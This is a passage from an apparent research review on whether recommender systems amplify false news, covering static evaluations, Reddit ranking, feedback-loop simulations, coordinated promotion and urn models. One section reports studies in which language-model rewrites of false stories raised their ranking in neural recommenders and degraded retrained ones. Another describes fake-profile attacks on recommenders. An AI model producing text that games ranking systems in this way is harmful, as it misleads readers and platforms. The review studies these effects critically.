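The number of seeds explains most of the result, and nearly all of it in HealthStory. Under popularity ranking, the average false story there started with 1,437 seeds, or 27% of users, and ended the threshold simulation with 28%. Under the network-based method, it started with 97% and ended with 99%. Stories had little chance to cascade because the collection contained fewer follower links than users. The measured spread in HealthStory therefore mainly reflects the assumption that everyone shares whatever the recommender shows them. PolitiFact had about three links per user, and stories travelled further, from 41% of users to 52% under popularity ranking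 and from 18% to 36% under the network-based method.

The averages also seem to leave out false stories that an algorithm recommended to nobody. HealthStory's 5,406 lists had 54,060 places, so at most ten stories could have had the 5,256 seeds reported for the network-based method. An algorithm that showed every user the same false story would therefore do worse by this measure than one that showed each user five different ones, even though the second made five times as many false recommendations. The cascade result is evidence that popularity ranking can make a single false story very widely known, but it is not good evidence that such ranking increases the total amount of false news people see.

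In the independent cascade model, the chance that an account persuades a follower is one divided by the number of accounts that person follows in the data, so someone who follows only one account copies everything it shares. This helps to explain why false stories reached 37–48% of users even under the content-based method.

How the algorithms compare also varies from study to study. Item-based filtering was among the worst for false news in Pathak and colleagues' lists, but among the safest in the COVID-19 data. In a simulation of 200 users, Jakobsen and colleagues found that it was first or second best on every measure and that popularity ranking was the worst. But they gave false stories 1.5 times the starting engagement of true ones, which favours false stories under any ranking that rewards engagement. A developer could not safely choose an algorithm from these results without testing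 it on the platform's own data.

An easier pattern to generalise is that collaborative filtering gave people more of what they had already shared, so the lists contained less false news for some users and more for others. When Pathak and colleagues looked only at PolitiFact users whose past sharing was less than 60% false, the lists contained much less false news, at most about 30%.

### Reddit's politics community

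*Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) found the same kind of division among people who comment on political news on Reddit. Members of its main politics community post links to news articles and discuss them. At the time, everyone saw the posts in the same order, based on votes and age. A post needed ten times as many net votes to make up for being 12.5 hours older.

Posts near the top get more comments, partly because more people see them and partly because they were interesting enough to get there. To separate these causes, Moehring compared neighbouring posts where only a tiny difference in score decided which ranked higher. Moving from second place to first increased the comments a post received in the next 20 minutes by about 44%. The effect was much smaller further down the page.

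Moehring combined these estimates with the comment histories of roughly 8,300 very active users in a model. In it, a user's chance of seeing a post depends on the post's position. Their chance of commenting on a post they have seen depends on the publisher's credibility and political slant, and on how many comments the article generally attracts. Moehring then reordered the top 25 posts in each snapshot of the page and estimated which ones users would have commented on.

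| Ranking | Change in engagement | Share of engagement with high-credibility publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's own | – | 79.0% |
| Random | −11% | 79.0% |
| By predicted engagement, same for everyone | +21% | 79.9% |
| By predicted engagement, personalised | +23% | 79.0% |
| By predicted engagement with high-credibility publishers | +17% | 90.0% |

On average, ranking for engagement did not reduce the credibility of the publishers users engaged with. But under the personalised ranking, 41.3% of users engaged with a smaller share of high-credibility publishers than before, and for some the share fell by more than ten percentage points. These losses were concentrated among users who already commented more on less credible publishers. Most of the others saw a small improvement. The average can stay the same despite such losses, for example if six users in ten gain 2 points and the other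 four lose 3.

When the engagement ranking was the same for everyone, hardly any user's share changed much, so the division came from personalisation, which added only about two percentage points of engagement. A test that reports one average for a whole platform can therefore miss the people most likely to be affected. In the Facebook data from 2020, a small minority of users saw most of the content from untrustworthy sources. If personalisation works on Facebook as it does in Moehring's model, it would increase the exposure of the users who already see the most of this content.

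In the model, Reddit would lose 5% of its engagement if it switched from the personalised engagement ranking to ranking only for engagement with credible publishers. A compromise that gave credibility some weight would raise the average user's high-credibility share by 6.8 percentage points and reduce engagement by 2%. Personalisation also helps limit these losses, because the platform can look for the credible articles that each user is most likely to discuss.

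The model covers only very active users, so Moehring also trained a matrix factorisation recommender on comments by more than 500,000 people and examined its recommendations for over 180,000. Again, the recommender would have shown most users more credible publishers than Reddit's ranking did, but a substantial minority less credible ones. Moehring could also check this recommender against real behaviour, which is rarely possible in static tests. When chance put one of two nearly tied posts on top, the top position increased comments more among users who the recommender had predicted would prefer that publisher.

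These are still one-step estimates, and the supply of articles is also fixed. The 25 posts had already risen to the top through users' votes, in a community whose rules require a link to a news article under its original headline. An engagement ranking applied to every new post might select worse material. A ranking based on likes or shares instead of comments might also have been less favourable to credible publishers, because comments resemble the replies in Li and Gao's data, where low-credibility posts attracted fewer replies than mainstream ones.

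The study measures credibility by a rating of the publisher, and a comment may well be an attempt to correct the article. The study therefore shows how personalisation sorts people by the sources they discuss, not how many false claims they believe or pass on. The main finding remains in the 2024 version, which Moehring retitled *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media*.

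### Recommenders that read the text

Collaborative filtering works poorly for stories that nobody has shared yet, which is a serious weakness for news. Many news recommenders therefore use neural networks that turn an article's text into numbers and compare them with the numbers for articles the user has already read. An article's writing style can then directly affect its ranking.

In *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested two recommenders of this type, LSTUR and NRMS. Both used BERT, an older language model, to process the text. The data came from 5,000 Twitter users who had shared celebrity stories checked by the website GossipCop. In each test, the recommender ranked 20 candidate stories, half true and half false. With articles written by people, about 56% of the top five were true. Both recommenders slightly favoured the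 true stories, although neither had information about which stories were true.

Hu and colleagues then added versions of the same stories written by two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Some were paraphrases. For false stories, they also asked the models to make the text more convincing, or to write a new article from the title and some of the sentences. The false share of the top five rose in every case, though sometimes by less than one percentage point. It was highest, at just over 50%, with Llama's "more convincing" rewrites, which removed the advantage of true stories.

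Hu and colleagues think the cause is familiarity. Measured with BERT, a language model, machine-written articles were more predictable than human-written ones. Among the human-written articles, true stories were more predictable than false ones, which may be why the recommenders had ranked them higher to begin with. If so, the recommenders were responding to style, and a false story could gain an advantage by imitating the style they ranked highly.

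However, the comparison was uneven. The language models only paraphrased the true stories, because heavier rewriting might have introduced errors, but they revised some of the false ones more thoroughly. A news organisation that used the same tools to polish accurate articles might gain as much. The results for celebrity gossip may also not apply to politics or health, and the candidate lists were half false, which is far from what most users see.

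*A Preliminary Study of ChatGPT on News Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and Malthouse, 2023) tested a large language model as the recommender itself. ChatGPT chose from lists of real articles for 30 users and predicted their clicks less well than four neural recommenders, including LSTUR and NRMS. With some prompts, it also gave about one user in ten article identifiers that did not exist. The researchers call these "fake news", but they did not test whether ChatGPT favoured real articles containing false claims. ChatGPT's performance in 2023 is also a poor guide to current models.

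Hu and colleagues did not test recommenders of that kind either, but they examined what happens when machine-written articles enter the training data of the older ones. They replaced a growing share of the human-written articles with machine-written versions and retrained the recommenders. When the false articles were the ones a model had written from a title and a few sentences, false news eventually overtook true news in the top five. However, the researchers decided how many articles to replace, and the users who shared each story stayed the same, so the recommenders' rankings had no influence on their later training data.

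## What changes when the system retrains on its own output

Hu and colleagues chose what entered their recommenders' training data. To see what happens when a recommender's own output shapes that data, researchers have to run the whole feedback loop, often for dozens of rounds. Outsiders can rarely do this on a real platform, so they simulate the users. Most of these simulations concern shopping, films, music or political slant, and only a few include false news.

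### Diversity in shopping and music

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) examined whether recommendations broaden or narrow what each person consumes. They evaluated the same eight recommenders in two ways and got answers that look contradictory. Their data did not include news. They used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers, covering 1,448 items, and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists.

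The simulation works as follows:

1. The recommender trains on the first months of real records.
2. On each simulated day, the users who were active on that day in the real data become active again, and each takes as many items as they did in reality.
3. For each item, the user follows the recommender with probability η, called the adoption rate, and picks from its list of 20. Otherwise the user picks from a separate set, in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are ones the user has often chosen before and 20% are new to the user.
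4. The simulator adds the choice to the log.
5. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the log.

The simulation runs for 24 months, with η set to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%. The recommenders include item-based filtering, a form of matrix factorisation called BPR, and several neural networks.

Barlacchi and colleagues measure a person's diversity with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a higher value means less diversity. The coefficient is 0 if the person has taken every item in their history equally often, and it approaches 1 if one item accounts for nearly all of that history.

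They first took what they call the static view, comparing final results at different adoption rates. Gini coefficients were generally lower when people followed recommendations more, slightly on Amazon and sharply on Last.fm, so recommendations seemed to broaden consumption. They then followed each simulation through time. The average coefficient rose month after month for all eight recommenders in both datasets, and they conclude that the apparent gain in diversity is illusory. A few months earlier, in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), the same team had concluded from a similar simulation of Amazon purchases that the loop increases individual diversity, with coefficients 11–35% lower at full adoption than at none.

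The two results are compatible. Suppose the coefficient rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over two years without recommendations, and from 0.2 to 0.4 with them. Diversity falls over time in both cases, but it is always higher with recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues describe roughly this pattern. The adoption rate affects where each curve starts, and the curves then rise similarly. They report the decline at every adoption rate they simulated, including zero, where nobody follows the recommender. The decline is therefore weak evidence that recommendations narrow what people consume.

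The measure could also show a decline when a customer's habits have not changed. A customer might buy coffee every month, along with one product they have never bought before. After one month, they have bought two items once each, and the coefficient is 0. After a year, they have bought coffee 12 times and 12 other products once each, and the coefficient is 0.42.

The results on concentration are better evidence of a loop. With the recommender SpectralCF on Amazon, the Gini coefficient for total sales across all items was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Coffee sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. Concentration also rose faster at first at higher adoption rates, before slowing down. But the adoption rate made little difference to concentration on Last.fm.

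A static test of how many different items each system recommends would have identified the three Amazon recommenders that went on to concentrate sales most sharply. Before the loop began, SpectralCF recommended less than 2% of the items to anyone, another neural method called DCN-V2 recommended 4%, and BPR recommended 7%. The other five each recommended at least 39%. If the same holds for news, developers could screen out the worst recommenders without simulating a loop, although they would still need labels to know whether the stories that gained exposure were false.

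### Training once and training repeatedly

Much of this research builds on *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018). "Algorithmic confounding" means that a log of clicks reflects the old recommender's influence as well as users' tastes, so a static test on that log favours recommenders similar to the old one. For example, many researchers test their systems on data from MovieLens, a film website that uses collaborative filtering. Chaney and colleagues warn that collaborative filtering will probably do well on such data because the site already uses it.

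The simulation had 100 users with fixed preferences and added ten new items in each round. Each user chose one item per round, based on its position in the list and a fairly accurate estimate of how much they would like it. In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, and ran for another 50. In the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

Chaney and colleagues then paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar, and measured how much the items they had consumed overlapped. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew every user's true preferences. When the recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When it was trained repeatedly, the overlap kept growing under every method except random recommendation, and users did not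 get items they liked better.

This comparison comes closer than the other simulations to isolating the effect of retraining, but the two versions differ in other ways. Recommendations ran for 50 rounds in one and 90 in the other. A model that trains only once also can't recommend items that appear after its training, and these users never take the same item twice, so its best suggestions gradually run out.

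The result also depends on how the researchers paired the users. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation and at first paired people by their true preferences, which seemed the natural reading. Matrix factorisation and content filtering then made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. When they switched to the original pairing, which changed one line of code among hundreds, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did.

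Both definitions are reasonable, as Winecoff and colleagues say. But a recommender judges similarity largely from behaviour, so the original method tends to select pairs of users who have already behaved alike. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem. Every method except random recommendation still produced more overlap than the ideal method, and popularity ranking produced the most. The finding that retraining makes a whole population more alike is therefore more secure than the finding about similar users.

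### Political slant in a news loop

Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee (2023), in *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation*, simulated a feedback loop with 40,000 real news articles. Each article had a label for political stance, from −2 (extremely liberal) to +2 (extremely conservative), with 8,000 articles for each stance. The labels don't indicate whether an article is accurate. The 500 simulated users belonged to five political groups based on a Pew Research Center survey.

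Each user first saw 140 randomly chosen articles, and their clicks trained a matrix factorisation model. Users then visited one at a time, for 40,000 visits in total. At each visit, the model recommended five articles and the user clicked on those that suited their views. The model retrained after every 200 visits, 200 times in total.

In one version, users' preferences never changed, but four of the five groups still read increasingly extreme articles. The exception was the "bystanders", who had mild views. In the other version, each article a user read strengthened their preference for its topics and stance, and the drift toward extreme articles was greater.

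The version with fixed preferences is better evidence for a loop, but some of the drift may be ordinary personalisation. Suppose a liberal reader clicks on 60% of the strongly liberal articles they see (scored −2), 40% of the mildly liberal ones (−1) and nothing else. If they see equal numbers of each, the average stance of what they read is −1.6. A recommender that has learned this taste will show mostly strongly liberal articles, moving the average towards −2, even if it learned only from clicks on randomly chosen articles. Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the loop by comparing their recommender with one trained on the same number of clicks on articles shown at random.

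When preferences could change, the simulation made radicalisation hard to avoid. Reading an article could strengthen a preference but never weaken one, so users could not lose interest or change their minds. The score also adds up a user's preferences instead of averaging them. Suppose a user has a preference of 3 for mildly liberal articles on some topic and 1 for mildly conservative ones, which gives a score of −2. If the user reads 30 of the liberal articles and 10 of the conservative ones, and each adds 0.03 to the matching preference, the preferences become 3.9 and 1.3. The ratio is still three to one, but the score is now −2.6, which counts as more radical.

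Zhang and colleagues also tested calibration, a remedy designed for static data. It reorders each user's list to match the mix in their early clicks. In the version with changing preferences, calibration slowed the drift among the most liberal and most conservative users but did not stop it.

Calibration did better in a different feedback loop. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) used it to match the popularity of recommended items, not their political stance, to users' past choices. They retrained recommenders 50 times on film, music and product ratings. On a large film dataset, calibration and another reordering method reduced popularity bias throughout, provided they strongly influenced the list. On a sparser set of product reviews, the benefit was sometimes small.

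Their simulated users picked one item at random from a list of 30 and had no preferences that could drift, which may help explain why the remedy lasted. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the remedy could control what users saw but not how each article they read strengthened their views.

### False and coordinated items in a loop

Jakobsen and colleagues simulated 200 users and labeled items as true or false. Of the 400 initial items, 10% were false. Users shared posts with their followers and received ten recommendations at each of 600 steps. Their choices became part of the data for later recommendations, but the researchers do not say how often the algorithms retrained.

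A user's interest in an item depended partly on its engagement score. Because false items started with higher scores, a user would rate a new false item 50% higher than an equally suitable new true one. Scores decayed by about a tenth per step, so without further engagement a false item took four steps to fall to a true item's starting score. Bots that readily shared misinformation made up 7% of the accounts.

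The table shows the average share of accounts that were "infected". An account becomes infected when it engages with a false item. The table also shows how the share of false items among recommendations compared with their share among all items.

| Ranking | Infected accounts | False share of recommendations, relative to all items |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 47.6% | +5.8 points |
| Random | 40.5% | +0.2 points |
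| User-based | 39.8% | +0.7 points |
| Item-based | 26.7% | −1.8 points |
| Content-based | 26.3% | −1.2 points |

Popularity ranking did worst, but its margin varied because the false share of its recommendations spiked when a false item became briefly popular. Under item-based filtering, the false share fell slightly over time. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that the algorithm got better at telling items apart as it collected more data, so in this case the loop may have reduced misinformation.

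They never ran the same simulation with the recommenders frozen, so they can't show how much of any result came from the feedback loop. They note that their findings mostly agree with those of earlier static tests. The main exception was item-based filtering, for which the static tests had already given conflicting results.

Li, Shao and Lyu (2026), in *CoSimRec*, studied coordinated promotion, in which a group of accounts works together to push certain items. They simulated news, film and music services, each with 200 accounts and 1,000 items, of which 40 were targets for promotion. Nobody had judged the targets true or false. The coordinated accounts interacted with the targets 1,120 times over 30 steps, and the rankers updated their scores after each step. The researchers repeated every simulation without the campaign and compared how many places in ordinary users' top-ten lists went to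 the targets.

Under random ranking, the campaign made almost no difference. Under popularity ranking, it gave the targets an extra 2.6% of the places in news, 14.1% in film and 47.0% in music. Ranking that also factored in each user's interests and an item's freshness gave them an extra 8.4%, 15.6% and 39.4% in the same three areas. The researchers suggest that music was more vulnerable because people play the same artists repeatedly, whereas news stories soon lose their relevance.

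The coordinated accounts stayed active throughout, so the effect was not just a small initial push growing on its own. Li, Shao and Lyu found that exposure depended mainly on the ranking rule and the coordinated activity, and less on how they modelled ordinary users' reactions.

Static tests can also mislead. In a standard attack test on a small film dataset, fake profiles at a rate of 5% raised an obscure film about 1,250 ranks on average, but it didn't reach anyone's top 20. At 20%, it reached nearly everyone's top 20. A researcher who measured only the change in rank would have seen a large effect in both cases. In a loop where the recommender retrained, using a larger film dataset, the fake profiles gained essentially nothing at rates up to 15% and about 3.5% of the places at 25%.

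### What the simulators assume

Sceptics object that a simulator can reproduce the behaviour its designers built into it. Jakobsen and colleagues' result for popularity ranking follows almost directly from the head start they gave false items, so it can't help settle whether false news is more engaging in reality.

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, changed one such assumption and reversed the result. Their simulated video site had 600 users and 600 videos, from far left to far right, and the videos at either end appealed strongly to only a few users. The recommender offered each user 20 videos that similar users had watched. When users picked from these at random, as automated audits often do, the recommendations became more extreme. For users who had started with one far-right video, the far-right share rose from about 13% to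 17% over 20 steps. When users instead picked according to their preferences, they watched less extreme content on average than they would have chosen from the full catalogue without a recommender.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated users with fixed preferences, but they found a drift towards extremes. Their baseline was different, since they compared later reading with clicks on randomly chosen articles. Extreme views were also common in their simulation, held by two of the five groups and expressed in 40% of the articles. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues stress that their own result depends on how niche the content is, not how extreme. It might therefore not apply to a false story with broad appeal.

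Results also depend on how researchers define a filter bubble. Winecoff and colleagues examined four earlier simulations that reached conflicting conclusions about what causes filter bubbles. Some measured whether each person's choices narrowed over time, while others measured whether different people's choices became more alike. In one simulation that measured both, recommendations prevented the narrowing but made people's choices more alike.

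The main loop simulations differ in nearly every important assumption:

| Simulation | Retraining | New items | How users choose | Based on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Once, or every round | Ten per round | By expected enjoyment and position in the list | Effect of list position |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Monthly | None | From the list or independently, depending on η | Past choices, daily activity |
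| Zhang and colleagues | Every 200 visits | None | By political stance and topic | Articles, political groups |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | Every round | None | At random from 30 items | Starting ratings |
| Jakobsen and colleagues | Not specified | Users post them | By interests, credulity and engagement | None |
| CoSimRec | Scores updated every step | None | By a formula with many factors | Starting data; clicks in one news test |

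The adoption rate, meaning the share of choices that follow recommendations, clearly matters, at least for concentration on Amazon. Barlacchi and colleagues tried rates from 0 to 100% but did not estimate the real one. In Holzleitner and colleagues' simulation, every choice comes from the recommended list, which probably overstates the recommender's influence.

Researchers know less about the effect of the retraining interval. Barlacchi and colleagues said in 2025 that it probably matters but that they had not tested it, and they used monthly retraining again in 2026. Chaney and colleagues compared training once with training every round, but did not test any intervals in between. An interval that suits shopping may be far too long for news, where a false story can spread and fade within days.

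The supply of new items is probably just as important for news. In a simulation with a fixed catalogue, a story can collect clicks until the run ends, whereas on a real feed newer stories would soon replace it. The simulation could therefore exaggerate how far one false story gets ahead. But a fixed catalogue also leaves out how publishers respond to the ranking, so it could understate the growth of false news as a whole.

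Researchers have fitted only some of these assumptions to data. Barlacchi and colleagues used real records to set daily activity and estimate how readily each user tries new items, but they took the 40/40/20 mix for independent choices from earlier simulations. Zhang and colleagues based their groups on a survey, but they did not use it to set how far reading an article strengthens a preference. Jakobsen and colleagues say they chose their values based on their own perception of social media.

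Li, Shao and Lyu did the most to check how users respond. For the news service, they replaced their formula with a model fitted to real clicks. The coordinated items' gain rose from 8.5% to 10.2% of places, so the original formula had not created the effect. But the fitted model was only modestly accurate. Given one article a user had clicked on and one they had not, it would rank the clicked article higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had no such check for film or music.

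Mixing in real behaviour is another way to keep a simulation from drifting too far. In *EchoTrace* (2026), only a set fraction of the recommended items enters the new training data, and the rest of the data comes from what users actually did in that period. That behaviour may still reflect the influence of whichever recommender the users had at the time.

Simulation can still isolate the effect of a single feature, which is hard to do with static data. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) argues that real datasets differ in too many ways at once, while a simulator can change one feature and hold the others constant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues varied user choice in this way. Winecoff and colleagues compare such work to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which showed that people's preferences about their neighbours could be enough to divide a city. Schelling's model was useful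 even though it didn't resemble any real city. By contrast, when American engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay in the 1950s to test a proposed dam, they had to calibrate it with measurements from the bay.

Like Schelling's segregation model, most of the loop simulations show what can happen under certain conditions. Retraining can concentrate attention or make reading more extreme, but the simulations can't predict how much false news X would show after another year of retraining. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) similarly warns against assuming that a system that does well in simulation will do well on a real platform. Its own simulations gave fairly encouraging results for the usual static evaluations, but they tested how well recommenders perform, not whether they spread falsehoods.

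### Static and loop tests on the same false news

The most direct way to find out what static tests miss would be to test several recommenders on one collection of labelled false news, first with their models frozen and then with the models retraining in a loop. No study found so far does this over many rounds with users who can ignore a recommendation.

Fernández and colleagues retrained their algorithms on COVID-19 claims, but they ran only one round and assumed that everyone accepted the top three items. Hu and colleagues tested frozen and retrained recommenders on the same celebrity stories, but no users responded to the rankings in between. Suitable labels also exist for other claims. *Learning to Control Misinformation* (2025), which proposes a closed-loop method for reducing misinformation on social networks, uses the labelled dataset LIAR2.

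A full comparison would also need a control group of recommenders that retrain equally often on responses to randomly chosen stories. Without it, researchers could mistake the effect of more data for the effect of the loop, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The simulated users should share true and false stories at rates measured on a real platform.

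## How one item can take over a feed

Retraining can concentrate attention on fewer and fewer items until one item, or one kind of item, takes over the feed. A small made-up example shows how this could happen and how long it might take.

### Two stories with one click each

Suppose a platform has two stories, one false and one true, with one click each. It shows them in proportion to their clicks, so a story with three-quarters of the clicks gets three-quarters of the showings. When people see the false story, they click on it 12% of the time, compared with 10% for the true story.

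A static test would show both stories equally often. After 1,000 showings each, the false story would have 120 clicks and the true one 100, so the false story would have 54.5% of the total. In the loop, every click also brings more showings, which bring more clicks. The stories behave like two savings accounts that pay 12% and 10% interest. Both grow, but the gap keeps widening:

true clicks ≈ (false clicks)^(10/12)

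| Clicks on the false story | Typical clicks on the true story | False share of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 46 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 316 | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 91% |

Mathematicians call this process a randomly reinforced urn. The urn holds one ball for each click, and each story has its own colour. At every step, someone draws a ball at random, shows the matching story to a reader and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the reader clicks. Statisticians study such urns as a way to run clinical trials, because the method assigns more and more patients to the treatment that works better.

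*A Central Limit Theorem, and related results* (Aletti, May and Secchi, 2008) proves that the share of the colour with the higher average reward approaches 100%. The proof covers cases where many draws add no ball, which matters here because most people who see a story don't click. The power of 10/12 comes from a theorem in *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2008), which shows that the weaker option's count, divided by the leader's count raised to the ratio of the two rates, approaches a constant.

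The table assumes this constant is 1, a typical value, but it depends on early luck and varies a lot from run to run. According to the theorem's formula for the constant, the true story would still be ahead in about 21% of runs when the false story reached 1,000 clicks, and in about 6% when it reached a million.

The urn works the same way whether a story is true or false. If we swap the two rates, the true story takes over. If we make them equal, early luck decides the outcome. Every final share between 0 and 100% is then equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one story ends up with more than 90% of the clicks. Luck matters less if the stories start with more clicks. With ten each, the final share falls between about 29% and 71% in 19 runs out of 20.

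### How long it takes

The false story is certain to take over eventually, but it would take about 940 billion clicks to reach a 99% share of clicks. If it competed with 99 true stories instead of one, each with a click rate of 10%, it would take about as many clicks to reach just a 50% share.

A wider gap between the click rates would give the false story a much larger share of the clicks. If the rates were 17% for the false story and 10% for its one true competitor, matching the difference in retweeting that Vosoughi and colleagues found, the false story would have about 95% of the clicks by the time it had 1,000.

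Whether one story takes over also depends on the rule for showing stories. A platform that always showed the story with the most clicks would give the whole feed to whichever story got the next click. The false story would get that click 54.5% of the time, so the share from the static test becomes the probability of an immediate and complete takeover.

A platform could also divide each story's clicks by its showings to find the actual click rates, 12% and 10%. If it showed the stories in proportion to those rates, the false story would stay at 54.5% of showings. If it always showed the story with the higher rate, the false story would fill the feed once the platform had learned the rates. Like Germano and colleagues' model, the urn is closer to a "most popular" list than to X's feed.

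Showing some stories at random, known as exploration, limits how far one item can take over a feed. Suppose the platform picks a story at random for 10% of showings and uses click counts to choose the rest. The false story would eventually settle near 77% of showings, regardless of how many clicks it happened to get early on. If 1% of showings were random, it would settle near 97%. In Germano and colleagues' long-run formula, a false story's advantage levels off even without exploration.

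### When clicks change tastes

The readers in the urn example have fixed tastes. If reading about a subject makes people more interested in it, they also click on it more often, which strengthens the feedback loop in a second way.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model this for a single user. A number represents the user's interest in each item, with positive values for liking and negative ones for dislike, and it changes depending on whether the user clicks. They call the user's interests "strongly degenerate" if they move ever further from where they began:

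‖μₜ − μ₀‖ → ∞

Here μₜ is the list of the user's interests at time t, and the bars stand for the overall distance between the two lists. Interests are "weakly degenerate" if, for any limit, this distance exceeds it at some time, even if it shrinks again afterwards. Both definitions describe the user's tastes, not the feed, and count a growing dislike as much as a growing liking.

Jiang and colleagues prove that showing an item forever leads to weak degeneracy if there is some chance that interest rises when it is above a certain level and some chance that it falls when it is below that level. Even someone whose interest usually returns to neutral could meet these conditions, because an extremely long run of rises or falls would eventually occur by chance and carry their interest past any limit. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change be limited in size and that, at the extremes,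 interest keep moving outwards on average.

They then simulated a user with 100 items, five of which the system showed at each of 5,000 steps. Each item had its own fixed amount, between −0.01 and 0.01. A click added this amount to the user's interest, and ignoring the item subtracted it. They compared five ways of choosing items:

- **Random** picks any five.
- **Oracle** knows the user's current interests and shows the top five.
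- **Optimal Oracle** knows which items would become more interesting fastest with each click and shows those.
- **UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, estimates click rates from experience and adds a bonus for items it has rarely shown.
- **Thompson sampling** also learns from clicks, but it draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and shows the items with the highest draws.

UCB and Thompson sampling, the two methods that had to learn, soon narrowed the feed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Users' tastes changed fastest under Optimal Oracle, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random, so the more accurate recommenders did worse by this measure.

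Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item diverges in this simulation, but that can't be right for about half of the items. When an item's amount is negative, a click lowers the user's interest and ignoring the item raises it, so interest tends to return to neutral, as if the user gets bored with the item. The takeover still happened, because the recommenders found the items that didn't bore the user.

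A little exploration, in the form of random noise added to Oracle's scores, made the user's tastes change faster because the system found items that increased the user's interest faster than those it first ranked highest, but more noise slowed the change. In the two-story example, random showings only slow the leading story, but with 100 items they also help the system find the one best able to take over.

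Adding new items was a more reliable remedy. When the pool began with 100 items and gained five at every step, tastes stopped drifting under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling, but the two oracles still went back to showing the items they ranked highest. New items help because they let the system limit how often it shows each item. A system that shows five items per step and allows each item ten showings needs a new item every two steps.

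The evidence for this comes only from the model. When Jiang and colleagues looked for degeneration in MovieLens film ratings, whether they found it depended on how they measured a user's interest.

### Facebook's model of growing preferences

Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, so a click on one video gives no information about similar videos. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Facebook, dropped this assumption in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They used matrix factorisation, in which liking one video raises the scores of similar ones.

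They assume that users always like a video slightly more than predicted when the recommender predicts they will like it, and slightly less when it predicts they will dislike it. The difference is largest for moderate preferences and shrinks for strong ones. In most of their simulations, for example, a user with a predicted 67% chance of liking a video actually has an 83% chance.

The recommender uses the user's response to raise its estimate, but the user's preference then rises above that estimate again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has only one resting point, where the recommender gives every item a 50% chance, as if the user had no preferences. The resting point is unstable because any estimated preference, however slight, gets stronger with every update. The proof requires only that the items be varied enough to differ on every feature.

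This result follows almost directly from the assumption that users always run ahead. A user who got tired of a subject, or whose tastes stopped changing, would not fit the model. The proof also doesn't show how fast preferences grow, which Kalimeris and colleagues leave as an open question.

In simulations with 100,000 artificial items, and with real film and song ratings, a user's probability of liking each item moved towards 0 or 1. The recommender increasingly chose from the 5% of items that best matched the user's initial tastes. Since 5% of 100,000 is 5,000 items, a type of content was taking over rather than a single item.

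Kalimeris and colleagues labelled a small part of the artificial catalogue "problematic" and simulated users whose initial tastes leaned towards those items. These users' chance of seeing a problematic item kept rising even when such items made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Similar but acceptable items served as a "bridge" to the problematic ones. This suggests that a platform could delete most false stories on a subject and still lead interested users to the rest. Making the recommender learn more slowly from each reaction reduced the effect.

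The team also ran a three-week experiment on a Facebook video recommender. They chose users who had seen borderline nudity in an average of more than 25% of their videos over a week. Facebook's rules allowed such videos. For half of these users, the team multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1. Each group had about 37,000 people.

The two groups saw similar amounts of the penalized content at the start, but the treated group saw progressively less than the other. The treated group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. We would expect the growing difference if the penalty had weakened a feedback loop, but a penalty that large would reduce exposure even without a loop. Kalimeris and colleagues report only the difference between the groups, so we can't tell whether exposure was still rising among untreated users. The experiment shows that a platform can limit one type of content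 without losing engagement, but it did not involve false news.

### When opinions move as well

Other models follow a person's opinion on one issue, which can affect both what they click on and what the recommender learns. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019) simulated one reader in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*. The reader's opinion lies between −1 (fully against) and +1 (fully in favour), and every article takes one of these two extreme positions. The reader is more likely to click on articles they agree with, but each headline influences them whether they click or not.

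In one example, the reader's new opinion is 70% their current opinion, 15% their original one and 15% the position of the latest article. A reader whose opinion starts at 0.3 will click on 65% of the articles in favour and 35% of those against. The recommender tracks the click rate for each side and shows the side with the higher rate 95% of the time.

| | Average long-run opinion | Articles clicked |
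|---|---|---|
| Recommender settles on articles in favour | 0.6 | 77% |
| Recommender settles on articles against | −0.3 | 63.5% |
| Random articles | 0.15 | 50% |

The figures come from applying Rossi and colleagues' formulas to these settings. A few chance clicks early on can lead the recommender to settle on articles against the position. The reader's opinion then shifts until they prefer those articles, which makes the recommender's initially mistaken choice correct.

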